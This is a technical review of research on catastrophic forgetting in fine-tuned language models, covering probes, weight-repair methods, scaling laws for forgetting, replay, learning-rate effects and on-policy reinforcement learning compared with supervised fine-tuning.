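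Some information about the old categories can remain in other directions, where a probe can find it. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory, weight decay (a standard part of training that shrinks the weights) gradually removes this information. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies the average feature of an old category in those directions by 1 − ηλ. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, it falls to 37% of its original size after 100,000 steps. Information that a probe can read soon after fine-tuning may therefore be gone much later.

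In the experiments, replaying a little old data largely prevented deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took much more. The gap closed only when the network replayed nearly all the old data. With few stored examples, many different output layers classify those examples perfectly but put the boundary between categories in the wrong place for other images. The features can separate the categories, but the training data doesn't determine how the output layer should use those features.

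Pretrained networks, which may be the closest parallel to language models, showed almost no deep forgetting. This doesn't mean that they retained what they learned from each old task, because features from broad pretraining may separate the categories of many tasks that a network has never learned.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Training the probe finds a direction that encodes the information, but the model's later layers may not use it. A stronger test changes the activations along that direction and checks whether the model's answer changes. Similarly, if a probe can read harmfulness from the activations of a model that no longer refuses, that doesn't show that the model uses this information. Probes can also miss information. Deeb and Roger note that probes did poorly on models treated with one unlearning method, although certain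 prompts could still elicit the information.

*Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have no settled measure of forgetting inside a network. Different measures can disagree. In the two-part photograph experiment, a common similarity score compared the last block's representations before and after the second task. The score was only 0.22, where 1 means identical. The features had changed greatly but had lost little of the information a probe needed.

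When facts are arbitrary, testing a probe on held-out examples makes its results much easier to interpret. A probe trained on the universities of some invented people can only learn how the model represents universities, so its correct answers about other invented people must come from the model.

### Repairs that use the original weights

Two methods from 2026 restore a model's lost abilities after fine-tuning. Both work fairly well as repairs, but neither shows that the tuned weights still held the abilities.

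Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, assume that fine-tuning makes a few large, structured changes, which carry the new task, and many small ones that resemble random noise and do much of the damage. For each weight matrix they calculate the total change from the original:

Δ = W_tuned − W_original

The repair splits Δ into its singular components, keeps only those whose size is above a threshold, and adds them to the original matrix. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.86 times the median size. In one matrix of a Llama model, the repair kept 30 of 3,072 components.

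They tested the method on two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, after fine-tuning each on seven different tasks. Across nine other benchmarks, scores fell by at least three points in 30 cases and rose by at least three in 55. The table compares their repair with averaging the original and tuned weights equally, and with a pruning method that reverses 90% of the individual weight changes.

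| Repair | Lost performance recovered | Other gains kept | New-task score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the large components | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Average with the original | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| Reverse 90% of individual changes | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |

The negative figure means that benchmarks that had improved ended up slightly below their original scores. Keeping the large components gives the best balance, mainly because it preserves more of the gains. Its advantage in restoring lost abilities is small. After Qwen trained on medical questions, its score on school math problems fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair raised it to 81.6%, but plain averaging raised it to 85.9%. Averaging doesn't separate signal from noise, so moving closer to the original weights is probably enough to explain much of the recovery.

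This also limits what the repair can show about storage. The original weights contain every ability that fine-tuning damaged, and the method restores most of those weights, so it would probably bring back many abilities even if the tuned weights had held no trace of them. The repair does show that the model can keep most of the new skill without most of the changes, and that the large components alone do limited damage.

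The edit by Palit and colleagues restores much less of the original weights because it reverses only the largest component of each change, the kind of component that Abro and Tahir keep. Both edits may work in their own settings, since the two studies used different models, data and tests, but the harm is evidently not always in the small components.

HyperRepair leaves the tuned weights alone. Tang and colleagues attach a small side network, about 0.13% of the size of the model, that adds a correction to the model's last hidden state:

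h_repaired = h + λ(x) · h_side

The gate λ(x) lies between 0 and 1, depending on the prompt x. It should be near 1 for general questions and near 0 for questions in the domain the model was tuned for. A second network generates the side network for each new model from the average difference between the tuned and original models' activations on 150 general prompts. The repaired models also kept 99.5% of their average score in their new domains.

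However, the side network has its own source of information, because Tang and colleagues trained it and the network that generates it on about 71,000 labelled examples, most of them from the training sets of the 15 benchmarks they used for testing. Some repaired models then scored higher than the original, and the gain above the original level can't be the return of a lost ability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.4%, one tuned version 59.9%, and the repaired version 70.4%.

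The corrections also depend only partly on what each model has lost. Tang and colleagues gave every tuned Qwen model the same side network, with no information about how that model had changed. The average score was only 2.24 points lower, so about five of the seven points gained seem to come from a correction that suits all the models.

The tests did include models tuned for domains that the repair had never covered, which shows that the method works on new models. Testing whether a tuned model still stores its general abilities would require leaving those abilities out of the side network's training, for example by training it without any mathematics and measuring whether mathematical ability returned. Attaching a side network to the original model would also be a useful control, just as testing prompts on the original model is.

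### Partial and failed recoveries

If retraining restores half of a set of held-out facts, the model may have kept half of the facts and lost the rest, or it may have kept a weak trace of each one. Repeating the test with different random splits could help distinguish these cases. If the same facts return every time, they probably survived while others did not, but weak traces are more likely if different facts return.

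Erasure can also be partial within a single fact. A model that could once identify which of 300 universities a person attended might now only narrow the answer down to ten equally likely ones. Its accuracy on such questions would be 10%, but it would still have 4.9 of the 8.2 bits needed to identify the university. Counting correct answers would make the loss look almost complete, but the probabilities the model gives to each answer would show how much remains.

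Skills are harder to test than facts because the held-out questions are not independent. A model retrained on some long-division problems should get better at others even if it never knew long division, since it can build the method from multiplication and subtraction. For this reason, Deeb and Roger accept that their test doesn't cover skills such as programming. The best available comparison is a model that has the same related knowledge but never learned the skill. If both models need the same number of examples to learn it, the forgotten skill has probably left no useful trace. If the tuned model needs far fewer, it has kept a useful part of the skill, but not necessarily all of it.

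A failed recovery is weak evidence of erasure. Deeb and Roger note that if training hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others, even though the weights still held them. Trivedi and Melwani's experiments show how much the result can depend on the recovery method. They tried to restore the first task by moving the final weights in the direction they had moved during training on that task, but accuracy stayed near chance. A probe on the last block of the same network scored 46.8%, so the failed edit was not enough to determine whether any useful information remained.

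Failing to recover lost facts is stronger evidence that they were erased if the same method has already recovered other facts that were certainly present and hidden in a similar way. The evidence is stronger still if a range of prompts, probes and retraining runs also fail, and if the model relearns the old facts no faster than new ones. Erasure would then be the best explanation, although a better method could still recover some of the old facts.

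## Scaling laws for forgetting

Before fine-tuning a model, researchers can use a scaling law to try to predict how much it will forget. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that estimates a loss from a few quantities such as the number of trained weights or the amount of data. Kalajdzievski proposed scaling laws for forgetting in 2024, and a team at Apple followed in 2025 with one that covers models of different sizes.

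### Measuring drift from the original model

Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256. Some runs used OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Others used 100 news articles from September 2023, which were too recent for the model to have seen in pretraining. Each run took 260 steps of 32 examples each, and Kalajdzievski left the first 50 steps out of the analysis as a warm-up.

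He measured forgetting on Wikipedia articles as the cross-entropy between the original model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's. This score is above zero even before fine-tuning, because the original model spreads probability over more than one possible next token, so only the increase from that starting value counts as forgetting.

In the ARC example, accuracy fell from 54.1% to 52.0% while 32.8% of the answers changed. If the model gained no correct answers, it lost 2.1 points, and all the other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. If instead every change was between right and wrong, the model lost about 17.5 points and gained about 15.4, since losses and gains must add up to 32.8 points and differ by 2.1. The model could therefore have lost anywhere from 4% to 32% of the answers it originally got right, and a measure of drift doesn't show where in this range the loss lies.

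### A straight line and a power law

Across all six ranks, forgetting rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the new data fell:

forgetting = −1.7334 · L_new + 2.0481 (OpenOrca)

forgetting = −1.0615 · L_new + 3.1285 (news)

Lowering the fine-tuning loss (L_new) by 0.1 adds about 0.17 to forgetting on OpenOrca and 0.11 on news. An increase of 0.17 means the tuned model gives the original model's predictions about 16% less probability on average. The fit is close, with an R² (the share of variation the formula accounts for) of 0.945 on OpenOrca and 0.974 on news. However, most of the data points come from successive moments in the same few runs. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly, so the fit is weaker evidence of a direct link than it would be if the points were independent.

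The news runs may also have repeated some of their training text. The paper describes the examples as unique, but 260 steps of 32 examples need 8,320 of them, or more than 80 per article. If text was repeated, part of the fall in loss would be memorisation.

Kalajdzievski's second law predicts forgetting from P, the number of weights in the adapter, and N, the number of steps:

forgetting = S − C · [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

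He fitted the constants separately for each dataset. On OpenOrca, α is 0.035, β is 0.147 and ρ is 7.7, and on news they are 0.046, 0.104 and 7.6. As P and N grow, the bracket shrinks and forgetting approaches the ceiling S, which is about 1.0 on OpenOrca and 1.1 on news. R² rises slightly, to 0.960 on OpenOrca and 0.977 on news.

The exponents are hard to interpret separately because ρ magnifies both terms, so an example is clearer. For a rank-8 adapter on OpenOrca, doubling the run from 130 to 260 steps adds about 0.05 to forgetting. Replacing the adapter with a rank-256 one, which has 32 times as many weights, adds about the same amount. Within this range, forgetting depends far more on the number of training steps than on the number of weights trained.

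Kalajdzievski also tested both laws on methods he hadn't used to fit them. These included full fine-tuning, LoRA at ranks 1,000 and 2,500, training only the top three layers, and IA3, which trains about a million scaling factors. The power law had an R² of 0.87 and the straight line 0.19. The line worked for full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA, but IA3 and top-three-layer training forgot more than it predicted. Two methods can therefore reach the same new-task loss and forget different amounts, but neither of these exceptions offers a way to forget less.

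### Mixing in pretraining data

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, studied full fine-tuning and included replay in their law. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on text from 12 domains such as emails, legal documents and computer code. They used between 300,000 and 30 million tokens from each domain and mixed in up to 5% of pretraining text, for a total of 1,500 runs. They measured forgetting as the rise in ordinary loss on pretraining text, at the step where the loss on held-out text from the new domain was lowest. Their law is

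L_after = L_before + A · D^β / [(1 + Bp) · N]^α + E

Here D is the number of unique fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of model parameters, and p is the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The other constants differ between domains. In the formula, replay has the same effect as increasing the model's size. For mathematics, B is 9,135, so a mixture with 1% pretraining text reduces forgetting as much as making the model 92 times larger would.

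More fine-tuning data means more forgetting because the model trains for longer before it starts to overfit, so D is partly a measure of training length. New text may also do more harm than repeated text. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Olmo3-7B lost less accuracy on MMLU when trained repeatedly on the same examples than when trained on additional ones.

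The table shows the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens, calculated from Bethune and colleagues' coefficients. The values are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

| New text | 41M model, no replay | 41M model, 1% replay | 1.27B model, no replay | 1.27B model, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Computer code | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
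| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Mathematics | 1.8 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

A rise of 1.8 is severe, because it means the model gives the correct next token, on average, about a sixth of the probability it gave before.

In Bethune and colleagues' law, mixing in 1% pretraining data divides the middle term by about 2 for Wikipedia, 28 for mathematics, and between 2.5 and 6 for most domains, but leaves E unchanged. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that 1% prevents forgetting.

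E is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain, and it may depend little on the new text. Pretraining ended with a very low learning rate, which lowers the loss, and fine-tuning used a higher one, which undoes some of that gain. Bethune and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the model continued training on pretraining text. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) includes a separate term for such learning-rate effects in its law. In the table, E accounts for 30% to 70% of the rise in loss for the 1.27-billion-parameter model without replay.

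The law's average error is 0.49%. When Bethune and colleagues fitted it only to the three smaller models and to datasets of at most 3 million tokens, its error on larger models and datasets was 0.83%. These errors are percentages of the whole loss, not of the increase caused by forgetting. If the loss is 3, an error of 0.83% is 0.025, nearly a quarter of the 0.11 increase that the law predicts for the largest model on scientific papers. Even a version of the formula that left out the loss before fine-tuning had an average error of only 1.05%, so a small error doesn't show that the law predicts forgetting precisely.

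In one run, replay required only about 600,000 tokens of old text and hardly changed the loss on the new domain. When new data was scarce, replay sometimes lowered that loss. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found a similar benefit. Mixing in the best share of general text lowered the loss on the target task as much as 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code would have.

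The 1% rule does not always hold. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that replay alone, at 1% or 10%, had little effect on a one-billion-parameter model. One possible reason, based on Bethune and colleagues' law, is that models of this size forget less to begin with.

Protecting the loss on pretraining text may also fail to protect a chat model's behaviour. In *CapTrack*, half the instruction-tuning examples were general, yet many measures still fell. The general examples didn't come from the models' own training data, and the measures include style, so this doesn't directly test the rule.

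### Whether larger models forget less

In Bethune and colleagues' law, larger models forget less. For scientific papers α is 0.74, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the middle term by 40%. Similarly, *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that after fine-tuning on some language pairs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 kept its ability on other pairs much better than the half-billion version. Harmon and colleagues also found slightly less forgetting in larger models when they counted lost answers. But in Luo and colleagues' BLOOMZ experiments, larger models forgot more, with the average relative drop on MMLU growing from 9.54% at 1.1 billion parameters to 18.37% at 7.1 billion. *CapTrack* found no consistent link with size between 4 and 80 billion parameters.

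Whether larger BLOOMZ models forget more depends on how one measures the drop. They lost more percentage points of accuracy because they started higher and every size finished close to guessing. As a share of accuracy above guessing, however, the largest model lost 92% and the others lost everything, although this difference is too small to mean much.

Bethune and colleagues' comparison avoids this floor but has other confounds. They set each model's fine-tuning learning rate to a thirtieth of its peak pretraining rate. The two largest models had a lower peak, so their fine-tuning rate was 30% of the rate used for the other three. Larger models had also pretrained on more text, roughly in proportion to their size. Either difference could explain some of the apparent benefit of size in their law. However, a law fitted to the three smaller models, which shared one learning rate, still predicted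 the larger ones fairly well, which is some evidence that size itself matters.

The effect of model size may also depend on the new data. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained open Pythia models on new text, choosing each learning rate by how well the model learned that text. After training on Korean, the loss on other kinds of text rose by 0.66 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.51 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. After training on mathematics, it rose slightly more in the larger model (0.056 against 0.043), and after training on code, the increases were almost equal. The smaller model's Korean results varied a lot between runs, but the pattern suggests that size helps most when the new text is very different from the old.

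The studies also stop training at different points. Kalajdzievski suggests that larger models forget more because they reach a lower loss on the new data, although he tested only one size. If he is right, comparing models after a fixed number of steps could favour the smaller one, while comparing them at equal new-task loss might not. A fair test would train models of several sizes on the same data, tune the learning rate separately for each, and compare them at the same new-task loss.

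### Average loss and lost knowledge

Both laws measure forgetting as any change in a model's predictions, including changes that better prompts or brief retraining could reverse. A law fitted to the outputs of Zheng and colleagues' model would treat the model's whole collapse as forgetting, although nearly all the facts survived. Briefly training tuned models on ordinary web text, as Zhang and colleagues did, could help separate the two kinds of loss. Researchers could do this for every model in a scaling study and refit the law to the loss that remains.

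Rising loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. *Replay on Demand* (2026) uses rises in loss to decide when to replay old data during training. These rises matched drops in task performance less well for Qwen3.5, especially on reasoning. For that model, the researchers had to use other text in place of the pretraining data. Divergence from the original model has the same weakness. In one small comparison in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), greater divergence often went with less forgetting.

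A law for the average loss doesn't predict which facts a model will forget, and predicting them is difficult even with detailed measurements of each fact. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tracked each fact's margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. They shifted the weights slightly at different points in a fine-tuning run and measured how each margin changed. From these measurements they could predict the effects of other small shifts, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

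Five preregistered predictions about forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any on which the method had been checked. A calculated upper limit on the probability of forgetting held in all 112 conditions tested, but it covers only facts whose response to small shifts changes little during the run compared with their margin.

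Among work from 2026, the two timescales that Luo, Lee and colleagues measured come closest to a law that separates changed behaviour from lost knowledge. Their artificial grammar has several levels, with rules at the bottom producing the visible symbols and rules higher up governing longer stretches of text. The time a model takes to stop using the dropped rules grows with the level ℓ:

t ∝ m^(ℓ/2)

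Here m is the number of alternative rules that remain for each symbol. When m is 3, the model takes about five times as long to drop rules at the fourth level as at the first. But its internal representations of the dropped rules begin to deteriorate at about the same time at every level the researchers measured. Weight decay made this deterioration start earlier, while a penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented it.

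### Whether equal performance means equal forgetting

Kalajdzievski argued from his linear law that, with conventional fine-tuning, reaching a given performance on new data brings a corresponding amount of forgetting, which neither stopping early nor training fewer weights avoids. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly argues from theory that forgetting is unavoidable when fine-tuning on a single task. In its analysis, the harm to an old task is proportional to √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the similarity between the old task and the new one. A new task identical to the old one causes no harm, but one with a similarity of 0.9 still causes 44% of the harm that an unrelated task would.

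*CapTrack* reports that blending the tuned weights with the original ones preserved more of the old abilities but lost some of the gains in the new domain.

However, Kalajdzievski's main experiments varied only the adapter's rank, the number of steps and the dataset. He used one model and one optimiser, mixed in no old data and reported no comparison of learning rates. The theoretical argument also assumes training on the new task alone, so it doesn't cover replay. For the smallest model on mathematics, Bethune and colleagues' law predicts that mixing in 1% pretraining text cuts forgetting from 1.8 to 0.12, with almost no change in the loss on the new text.

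Han and colleagues reduced forgetting without any old data by changing one setting of the optimiser. A language model has an output embedding for each token, a vector that it uses to score that token as the next one. Training raises the score of the correct token and lowers all the others. A token that never appears in the new data therefore receives a tiny push downwards at every step. The Adam optimiser enlarges these pushes, because it divides each update by the typical size of the gradient:

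step = −η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

In this formula, m̂ is a running average of the gradient, √v̂ is its typical size, and ε is a small constant. When the gradient always points the same way, m̂ and √v̂ are nearly equal in size, so even a tiny gradient produces a step of almost the full learning rate η. If √v̂ is 10⁻⁶, the default ε of 10⁻⁸ leaves the step at 99% of full size. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts it to 1%.

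Han and colleagues raised ε only for the output embeddings. This removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of their eight settings, which covered four model families and up to 12 billion parameters, and the models learned the new data as well as before. The smallest model, the exception, collapsed at its chosen learning rate but responded well at a lower one. The change has to happen during training, since editing the altered embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5% of the loss.

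The same mechanism helps explain why some domains cause more forgetting than others. Han and colleagues measured the share of the old text made up of tokens that are rare in the new data. For the Pythia models, this share was 34% with mathematics, 56% with code and 63% with Korean, and forgetting increased in the same order. Bethune and colleagues have to fit new constants for every domain, whereas this measure requires no training. The measure ranks domains for a given model but is much less reliable for comparing models.

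If the two timescales hold more generally, the learning rate η should matter as well. They imply that by the time a model's behaviour has changed, the random drift in its weights is proportional to √η. With a quarter of the learning rate, the model would need four times as many steps to learn the new behaviour but would drift only half as far.

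## When learning requires forgetting: capacity, learning rate and training data

A model's weights can hold only a limited amount of information, so a model that is already full has to lose old information to learn anything new. Neither a better prompt nor a lower learning rate can get around that limit. But models also forget a great deal when they have spare capacity, and how much they forget then depends on the size of the training steps and on who wrote the training text.

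### Models that have run out of room

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) start from earlier estimates that transformers store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters holds 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained one model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter and another on about 17,000, or 100 billion tokens in all. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing the models' predictions on the kind of text used in pretraining.

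The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, and the strength of the penalty determined the balance. Even when trained on both languages from the start, a model this small could not reach a low loss on both, whatever the share of Spanish in the mixture.

The penalty makes this better evidence of erasure than an ordinary drop in a score. If fine-tuning had only blocked access to the model's English, the penalty would have increased, and further training would have tended to reverse the change. Training can also fail to find a solution that exists, but that is less likely here because the models trained on both languages together did no better.

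Marek and colleagues repeated the test with models of different sizes and different amounts of pretraining, fine-tuning each until it reached a fixed target loss on Spanish or had gone through the data 100 times. Every model reached the target with a weak penalty but forgot a lot of English. The models kept their English when the penalty was strong, but the small or heavily pretrained ones never reached the target. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less.

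It is hard to say how many real models are this full. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, though some of the smallest recent models are trained on up to 60,000 per parameter. Tokens per parameter is also only a rough guide to how full a model is, since repetitive text takes up less room than varied text. Marek and colleagues did not measure how much information their models stored, and most of those models had 46 million parameters or fewer.

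### Replaying the model's own text

Replay normally needs old data, which developers often don't have. A language model can write a substitute, because pretraining teaches it to imitate its training text. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning and have it write documents from scratch. They then add a second term to the loss:

L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

The first term is the usual loss on the new data, the second measures how much the model changes on the replayed text, and λ sets the balance between them. In a simple test, a model with 2 million parameters learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and modular addition, one after another. Without replay, it lost each skill as it learned the next, but it kept all four when it replayed samples of the earlier tasks that it had generated itself.

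The replay term can use either next-token training, which treats each token in the sample as the right answer, or a KL penalty, which compares the tuned model's whole distribution over next tokens with the frozen copy's. Suppose the copy gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1. Next-token training pushes the model towards "Paris" on about nine samples out of ten and towards "Lyon" on the rest, while the KL penalty pushes it towards both probabilities every time. If the samples come from the frozen copy, the two methods have the same average effect, but the KL penalty is less noisy.

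The difference is larger on text from another source. Next-token training teaches the model to write like that source, which is one more thing to learn. The KL penalty only keeps the model's predictions on that text from changing.

Marek and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The model's pretraining data is not public, and a chat model may never have learned to write the user's side of a conversation, so it is unclear how to sample typical chats from it. When they gave the model only the token that marks the start of a document, it produced text much like pretraining data, including the start of a medical trial report, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code.

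With a KL penalty on these samples, the model learned Verilog and lost almost nothing on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. A KL penalty on public data from another model family, OLMo 3, worked just as well. But next-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no replay.

This is a good result for knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about how the model behaves in a chat, because the samples were documents rather than conversations and none of the three tests required long answers or following detailed instructions. Sample quality probably matters too. Replaying generated data helped very little in Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment, where most of the samples were faulty.

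### Why longer pretraining can increase forgetting

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found signs of a similar problem in an ordinary open model. They took copies of the billion-parameter model OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining performed better. Afterwards, the copy with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

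They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens. That fits the capacity account, since 3 trillion tokens is 3,000 per parameter for the small model and only about 430 for the larger one. But Springer and colleagues have a different explanation, which is that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to any change. They added random noise to the weights of small models, and the same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had trained. Noise contains nothing to learn, so new information can't have been pushing out the old. (A model that packs more into its weights might still be more fragile.)

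They show how this could happen in a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. With noise of size γ and d dimensions, learning the nth feature, of strength σₙ, changes the loss by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) · σₙ

Learning the feature removes σₙ² from the loss, but it also adds 2dγ²σₙ because the noise can now damage that feature. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 removes 4 from the loss and adds 1. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 removes only 0.09 and adds 0.15, so the loss ends up higher than if the network hadn't learned it.

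Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the sensitivity to the way developers end pretraining. The relevant quantity is sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards in the worst direction around the current weights. Plain gradient descent is only stable while

sharpness < 2/η

where η is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.001 the limit is 2,000, and at 0.0001 it is 20,000. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle into sharper regions. Language models use more complicated optimisers, so the limit doesn't apply exactly.

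Two of the models that Rofin and colleagues examined, SmolLM 3B and Apertus 8B, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose quickly once the rate came down. In SmolLM, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of pretraining tokens were the main cause, forgetting should have grown steadily before then.

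Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They also estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed, much as Springer and colleagues had done. Both papers therefore find greater sensitivity to weight changes, but they explain it differently. In Springer and colleagues' controlled runs, every model finished at a learning rate of zero, and those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. This seems to count against the decay explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because a longer run on the same kind of schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates.

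### Smaller steps to the same result

A low learning rate has the opposite effect in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each at a range of rates and compared them at the same training loss. The higher the rate, the lower the score on six tests of general ability. So two models can fit the new data equally well but forget different amounts. This is hard to reconcile with Kalajdzievski's view that a given performance on new data always comes with the same amount of forgetting.

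They explain it by looking at single training steps. A step rotates the model's internal representations away from the original ones in proportion to its length, but each increase in length lowers the loss by less than the one before. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the representations by 1 degree, and a step twice as long lowers it by 0.15 and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes three short steps and 3 degrees of rotation, or two long steps and 4 degrees.

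Rotation isn't the same as lost knowledge, though. Rofin and colleagues also matched their models on training loss rather than on performance on unseen examples of the new task.

In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on medical calculations from patient notes and on matching shop searches to products. On new examples of the fine-tuning task, a learning rate of 0.000001 gave about the same accuracy as rates 5 to 20 times higher, and it did much less damage to mathematics, coding and instruction following. They point out that many papers reporting severe forgetting had used those higher rates.

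Their theory puts an upper limit on the damage. If fine-tuning improves the loss on the new data by Δ, in steps of effective size λ (not the replay weight above), then

increase in old loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first, so even tiny steps don't guarantee zero forgetting. The theory also implies that the largest safe step shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens per example to which the model assigns very low probability. Bare labels contain few such tokens. Consistent with this, training on them in the product task tolerated a learning rate five times higher than training on written reasoning did.

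Lin and colleagues therefore propose giving less weight to unlikely tokens. They report that this beats the alternatives, but their medical comparison looks more like a trade-off. Averaged over three models, general ability rose from 69.2% with ordinary training at the same low learning rate to 71.7%, while accuracy on the new task fell from 53.4% to 50.1%.

A low learning rate can also greatly reduce how much the model learns. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Galician. In head-to-head comparisons with the original model, where 50% means no improvement, standard fine-tuning scored 89.0%, but the average score on four general tests dropped by 14.3 points. A small learning rate reduced that drop to 0.7 points but scored only 77.5% on Galician. The paper's method, which adapts the learning rate to the training loss, scored 90.0% on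 Galician with a drop of 2.4 points.

Lowering the learning rate also makes training slower. Marek and colleagues found that below a certain rate, lowering it further doesn't reduce forgetting and only increases the number of steps proportionally. Replay let them use a high rate and finish much sooner without the forgetting that a high rate usually causes.

### The case for on-policy training

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it generates during training. Supervised fine-tuning is off-policy because its answers come from elsewhere. Several papers argue that this difference is the main reason supervised fine-tuning causes so much forgetting.

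In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best retention each method reached at each level of new-task performance. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. They rewarded correct answers and did not penalize drift from the original model, but earlier abilities stayed almost unchanged as the models improved on the new tasks. With supervised fine-tuning, earlier abilities fell sharply as new-task accuracy got high, and in mathematics they fell even for small gains.

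The two methods minimise similar-looking losses:

L_supervised = −E[log π(y | x)], with y from the training data

L_RL = −E[A(x, y) · log π(y | x)], with y from the model

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y for prompt x, and A is the answer's reward relative to other answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already gives some of the time. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and two correct ones 30% and 10% of the time. Removing the wrong answer while keeping the ratio between the correct ones raises them to 75% and 25%. Of all the models that always answer correctly, this one is closest to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.92. If the training set contains only the rarer correct answer, the model becomes equally accurate, but its divergence is 2.3.

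Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove, under simplifying assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet, that reinforcement learning finds the solution closest to the original model. They call this preference RL's razor, and they argue that the distance itself determines forgetting. They measure it as the KL divergence between the original and tuned models on prompts from the new task, which requires no old data.

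They tested the measure most carefully on a small image network. They trained it to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, counting any digit of the right kind as correct, and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothes. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods, while measures of how far the weights or activations had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. Reversing the direction of the divergence gave 93%, so the choice of direction matters less than the paper suggests, which helps because the paper's proof concerns the reversed direction. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

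The best evidence for the role of distance is a supervised training experiment on the digits, for which the set of correct labels closest to the network's original predictions can be calculated. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on the answers the network learned to give, not on the algorithm used to train it.

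They also checked whether training on wrong answers helps reinforcement learning retain more. A version trained only on the model's correct answers retained as much as GRPO, while an off-policy method that used wrong answers forgot roughly as much as ordinary supervised training.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. A simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm caused as little forgetting as GRPO. Supervised training on new answers that the model wrote at the start of each pass through the data also reduced forgetting, so the data doesn't have to come from the latest version of the model.

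One of their results counts against the distance explanation. Supervised training on answers that the original model wrote once, before training began, still caused severe forgetting. If those answers are correct, they are about the closest target available, so the target's distance from the original model can't explain the forgetting. Something about the training itself, such as the learning rate, might explain it.

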